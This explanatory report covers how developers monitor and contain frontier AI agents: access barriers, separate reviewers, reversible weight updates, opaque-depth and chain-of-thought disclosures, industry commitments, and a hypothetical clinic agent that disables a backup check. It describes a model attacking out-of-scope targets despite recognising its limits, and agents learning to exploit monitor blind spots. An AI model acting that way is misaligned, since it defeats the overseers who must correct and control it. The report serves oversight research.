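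Monitoring at this level adds a computing overhead of 20% during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Developers can limit an agent's access without understanding the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them with several layers of software and network barriers, and has its strongest models try to get out. But barriers have to be set up correctly, and the September incident began with a misconfigured network service. Barriers also can't show what an agent would do with more freedom, since it may have behaved well only because it had no chance to misbehave.

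The main drawback of limiting access is that agents get less work done. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. A company that deploys an agent faces a harder choice, because an agent can't maintain software it isn't allowed to change.

Written instructions are a much weaker limit than a technical barrier. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Its reasoning also showed that it had often recognised the original limits and gone ahead anyway. Without readable reasoning, the same actions could have looked like a misunderstanding, and a developer might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

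### Keeping the reviewer separate from the agent

Developers can have an agent reviewed by a weaker model they trust or by an equally capable model they don't fully trust. Continual learning makes both options worse.

If developers trust a reviewer because they have tested it thoroughly, they need to keep it close to the version they tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* therefore recommends fixing the reviewer's weights and giving it very little access to the agent's memories. The agent must not learn from the reviewer's scores either. The paper leaves open how difficult this separation would be. The separation may never be complete, because an agent that works for months will notice which of its actions get blocked.

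A separate reviewer also knows less than the agent does. Suppose an agent deletes a lock file, which normally stops two programs from changing the same data at once. The agent has learned from experience that one tool leaves these files behind by mistake. A reviewer without that experience can't tell whether the deletion is safe. If the agent stored the lesson as a text note, the harness can show the note to the reviewer, and the reviewer can check it like any other claim. But if the memory consists of vectors, the developer must either share the memory with the reviewer, which might make the reviewer less independent, or leave the reviewer knowing less than the agent. Leaving the reviewer less informed removes the main reason for using one as capable as the agent.

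A commenter on the paper suggests that an agent and its reviewer could learn together, which might stop the agent from exploiting the same bias in the reviewer for long. This is a good objection to keeping reviewers fixed, because a fixed reviewer keeps its blind spots for as long as the company uses it. A reasonable compromise would be to replace the reviewer every few months with a new version that the developer has trained and tested without any contact with the agent. This would cost more, and each new reviewer would need its own tests.

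### Updates that someone can undo

If an agent's weights keep changing, a developer can still decide which changes to keep, for example by skipping any update that is based on outputs a monitor has rejected. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that this wouldn't make agents much less capable, though nobody appears to have measured the loss of capability in a leading model.

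Developers also need saved versions to go back to. Saving a trillion-parameter model every night for six months would take about 360 terabytes. Saving only an adapter 0.8% as large would take less than three terabytes. Storage is therefore a good reason to confine learning to an adapter, especially when thousands of customers each have their own version.

Saved versions can also help investigators find when a fault began. They can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. With 180 versions, this takes at most eight rounds. It works only if the fault appeared on a particular night, stayed, and shows up often enough for a test to detect. If the fault grew slightly each night, there is no single bad update to find. Restoring an earlier version discards anything useful the agent has learned since and doesn't undo what the agent has done.

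Bounds on learning deal with gradual change better than reversal does. A developer could suspend learning when the agent has moved a set distance from the tested version. But a tight bound may prevent the learning that customers are paying for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, might require unbounded changes to the weights. It also predicts that people will release open models with unbounded updates once the methods are common. If those models performed much better, companies with stricter limits would face pressure to loosen them.

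Filtering what the agent learns leaves less to undo, and it works best on text memory. But a strict filter would also remove some of the material that an agent needs to fix security flaws.

Scheduled retesting would have to combine quick checks with slower ones, such as a short set of tests before each nightly update and a full evaluation every few months, or sooner if the agent nears one of its bounds. If a company's agents learn separately, it would have to test a sample of them. If 2% of a large fleet had a serious fault that testers could recognise, a random sample of 100 agents would have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty agent. If only 0.1% had it, the chance would be below 10%. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common faults, but the company would still need monitors and access limits to contain rare ones.

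### Reporting opaque depth

All these measures work better if outsiders know what kind of system they are dealing with. In the week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest chain of computation with no readable step. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models used only internally. They would give the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of typical ones.

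Companies are reluctant to reveal their designs. Redwood thinks an outside evaluator could verify the numbers without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. A company could also publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated by the same published method. Outsiders would have learned more from Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 if it had used an open model instead, because they can calculate an open model's depth themselves.

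Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, who would run their own tests and publish their findings, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increased depth. It wants companies to publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design could be monitored safely, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. It would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to such designs. Redwood admits that companies would have to give up some intellectual property to do this.

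Measuring depth would miss some important changes. Redwood Research acknowledges that if a company's models were already deeply recurrent, the measure wouldn't reveal a switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors. Companies should therefore report separately whether agents communicate or share memories in vectors. Redwood also wants them to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, since the new model might inherit some of the deeper model's dangers. And because weight updates don't increase depth, an agent could change a great deal through nightly learning while its reported depth stayed the same.

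Disclosure doesn't limit anything by itself. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, and a maximum depth would turn that advice into a rule that people could check before training began. By Redwood's way of counting, a limit of 35,000 would allow about twice the depth of the deepest known open model, but would exclude a 100-layer model that reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors, which would have a depth of around 8.6 million. The 35,000 limit is only an illustration, and Redwood doesn't propose one. A strict limit could also exclude designs whose depth is high for harmless reasons, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and it wouldn't prevent silent reasoning that comes from better pretraining.

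### Five conditions for a useful chain of thought

Davies and Bearman (2026) propose a broader set of disclosures in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They describe CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions and choose one indicator for each from 21 candidates they scored for usefulness and practicality.

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes a CoT and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw CoTs and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
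| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation behind the answer | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after later training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses in standard tests |
| The CoT adds something to the record of actions | The monitor's results with actions only, the CoT only, and both |

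The faithfulness condition needs several tests because a CoT can mislead in different ways. Hint tests like Anthropic's can expose justifications the model made up after settling on an answer. Evaluators can test whether the model needed the reasoning by altering the CoT and seeing whether performance falls. They can also reword the CoT without changing its meaning, to test whether the exact words carried information a reader would miss.

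The last indicator also needs care, because the CoT's contribution can shrink for different reasons. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of one model's harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the CoT, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the next model, the gain is only five points. If the monitor now catches 80% from actions and 85% with both, oversight has improved. If it catches 60% from actions and 65% with both, the CoT has become much less useful. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for both detection rates as well as the difference between them.

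Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and found that no company reports every indicator, though each indicator is reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe tests, because they want companies to use the best methods available and have less opportunity to game a fixed test. But this also lets a company choose a test that makes its results look good. They suggest that outside evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit.

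Companies have reasons not to share raw CoTs widely, since rivals could train on them and the CoTs sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would give access only to governments, accredited researchers and similar groups. METR has already received raw CoTs from several companies under agreed terms. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural details that matter to a risk assessment, but warns that these details could easily leak.

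Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will put a company's reputation at risk if it lets monitorability decline. They acknowledge that Astra is evidence against relying on this. OpenAI reported the decline, faced much criticism and released the model anyway.

### What developers have promised

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the paper. Since then, OpenAI has made firmer commitments to procedures than to any particular level of monitorability.

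OpenAI now prepares safety cases and says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company says it tests monitorability during training and before deployment. It has also sometimes accepted delay, pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warned that similar declines would soon leave it much less confident of detecting misbehaviour, but this gives outsiders no clear point at which to expect the company to stop.

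Some OpenAI researchers wanted a firmer limit. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni said they had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. They wrote in a joint letter that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" while relying on it for safety. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising such concerns. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information.

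The letter's rule is simple, but companies would have to give up a lot to follow it. Better pretraining appears to reduce monitorability, so the rule, read strictly, would stop companies from making better base models until they found another way to monitor them.

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team oversee those controls, commission independent outside assessments of its safety practices, and have a board committee receive the findings. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, and none of the commitments in the summary specifies how monitorable a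 model must be.

OpenAI has since proposed something closer. In late November, Pachocki called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed on 30 November, says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, and proposes defining thresholds by perplexity alongside other evaluations. It doesn't say where the first threshold should be or how monitorable a model must be to pass it.

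InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal also leaves enforcement unresolved and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. That last limitation matters less for monitorability, which seems to decline more with better pretraining than with longer written reasoning.

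Joint limits also carry legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A lawsuit has already accused four of the companies of making such an agreement. Companies could presumably defend an agreement to publish the same measurements more easily than one to stop at the same point.

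Outside assessment has progressed further. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Outsiders most need to know whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards, and this is one of the claims the six will assess.

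OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already do business together, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such relationships.

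### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Rules for AI models often assume that a model doesn't change after release. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If a model can gain abilities through use, the computation used to train it before release becomes a worse guide to what it can do, and an audit done before release goes out of date.

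Some current rules do require companies to respond when a model changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI must reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. If an agent were updated nightly, the six-month check alone would allow about 180 versions between reviews. The duty to respond to changed capabilities is more useful, but only if someone tests often enough to notice the change. A sensible rule might require a new assessment whenever an agent changes beyond a stated limit, which would give companies a reason to keep updates small and measurable.

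Deciding who should be responsible is harder. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually makes it discriminate illegally. The insurance agent didn't intend the change and may have been unable to detect it. The developer knows most about the model but no longer controls it. Making the developer liable for everything might discourage useful products, while blaming the user would put the burden on the person least able to test the system.

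Regulators could require continuous monitoring of each customer's version, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could invade people's privacy. Regulators could instead set rules for how developers allow their models to change, which would require less information about each user. He stresses that all this remains speculative until general-purpose models learn this way. But unreadable reasoning may cause some of the problem sooner. Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

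### One maintenance agent over six months

Suppose a chain of 40 clinics uses agents to maintain its booking software, with one copy of the agent at each clinic. In late June, after six months of work, the copy at one clinic switches off a check on the nightly backups. A week later the clinic loses two days of appointments. The versions of this example differ only in how the agent learned. In each one, the harness has kept a complete log of tool calls and the agent writes a chain of thought (CoT).

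| What the overseer wants to know | Text notes | Nightly weight updates | Opaque shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The log shows it | The log shows it | The log shows it |
| What had it learned? | Read the notes | Test the changed model | Compare its behaviour with and without the memory |
| Can investigators rerun it? | Yes, with that day's notes and context | Only with that night's saved weights | Only with a saved copy of the memory |
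| When did the lesson appear? | Check the file's history | Test saved versions | Test saved memories, if there are any |
| Can they remove just that lesson? | Usually, if they find every note that repeats it | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Do January's tests still apply? | To the model, but only partly to the agent with its notes | Less certainly after each update | Less certainly as the memory grows |

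With text notes, the investigators search for "backup" and find the instruction "skip the backup check". In the file's history, they find an April note that said to skip it only on Sundays, when another program was using the disk. The agent dropped that condition when it shortened its notes in May. The investigators correct the note, run the original model with the new file, and confirm that it now leaves the check on. They can also search the other clinics' notes for the same mistake. Tracing the mistake this way is possible only if the company kept old versions of the files, and somebody could have prevented the accident only by reading the notes in May. The agent might also have acted for a reason it never wrote down, so before blaming the note, the investigators should delete it and see whether the behaviour disappears.

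If the agent learns through nightly weight updates, its lessons are not stored as sentences that investigators can find. If the company saved every version, the investigators can build a test that gives the agent an incentive to switch off the check, run it on the saved versions, and find that the behaviour first appeared on 12 May. They can then examine the sessions that the agent trained on that night and repeat the update without some of them. This could identify the cause, but it requires the company to keep months of sessions, which may contain patients' details. The investigators can restore the version from 11 May, but the agent then loses almost seven weeks of other lessons. If the company kept only the latest weights, the investigators can show that the agent now tends to switch off the check, but probably not where that tendency came from.

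Investigators have the least evidence when the memory is opaque and shared. They can clear it and see whether the agent stops switching off the check, which would show that something in the memory was responsible. Removing one part at a time may narrow down the source, but the lesson could be spread across many entries that different copies of the agent wrote. The CoT may contain only the conclusion that the check was unnecessary, because the agent worked out the rest while reading from memory.

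The other 39 clinics also have a problem, because their agents read the same memory. With text notes, the company could check all 40 agents in an afternoon. With separate weight updates, it could run the new test on each agent. With opaque shared memory, passing that test would be weak reassurance, because the lesson might affect another safety check that nobody had thought to test. The safest response would be to suspend all 40 agents and clear the memory, but every clinic would lose six months of learning. Before choosing such a memory, the company should ask how much better it is than text notes, and whether the clinics could manage without the agents for a week.
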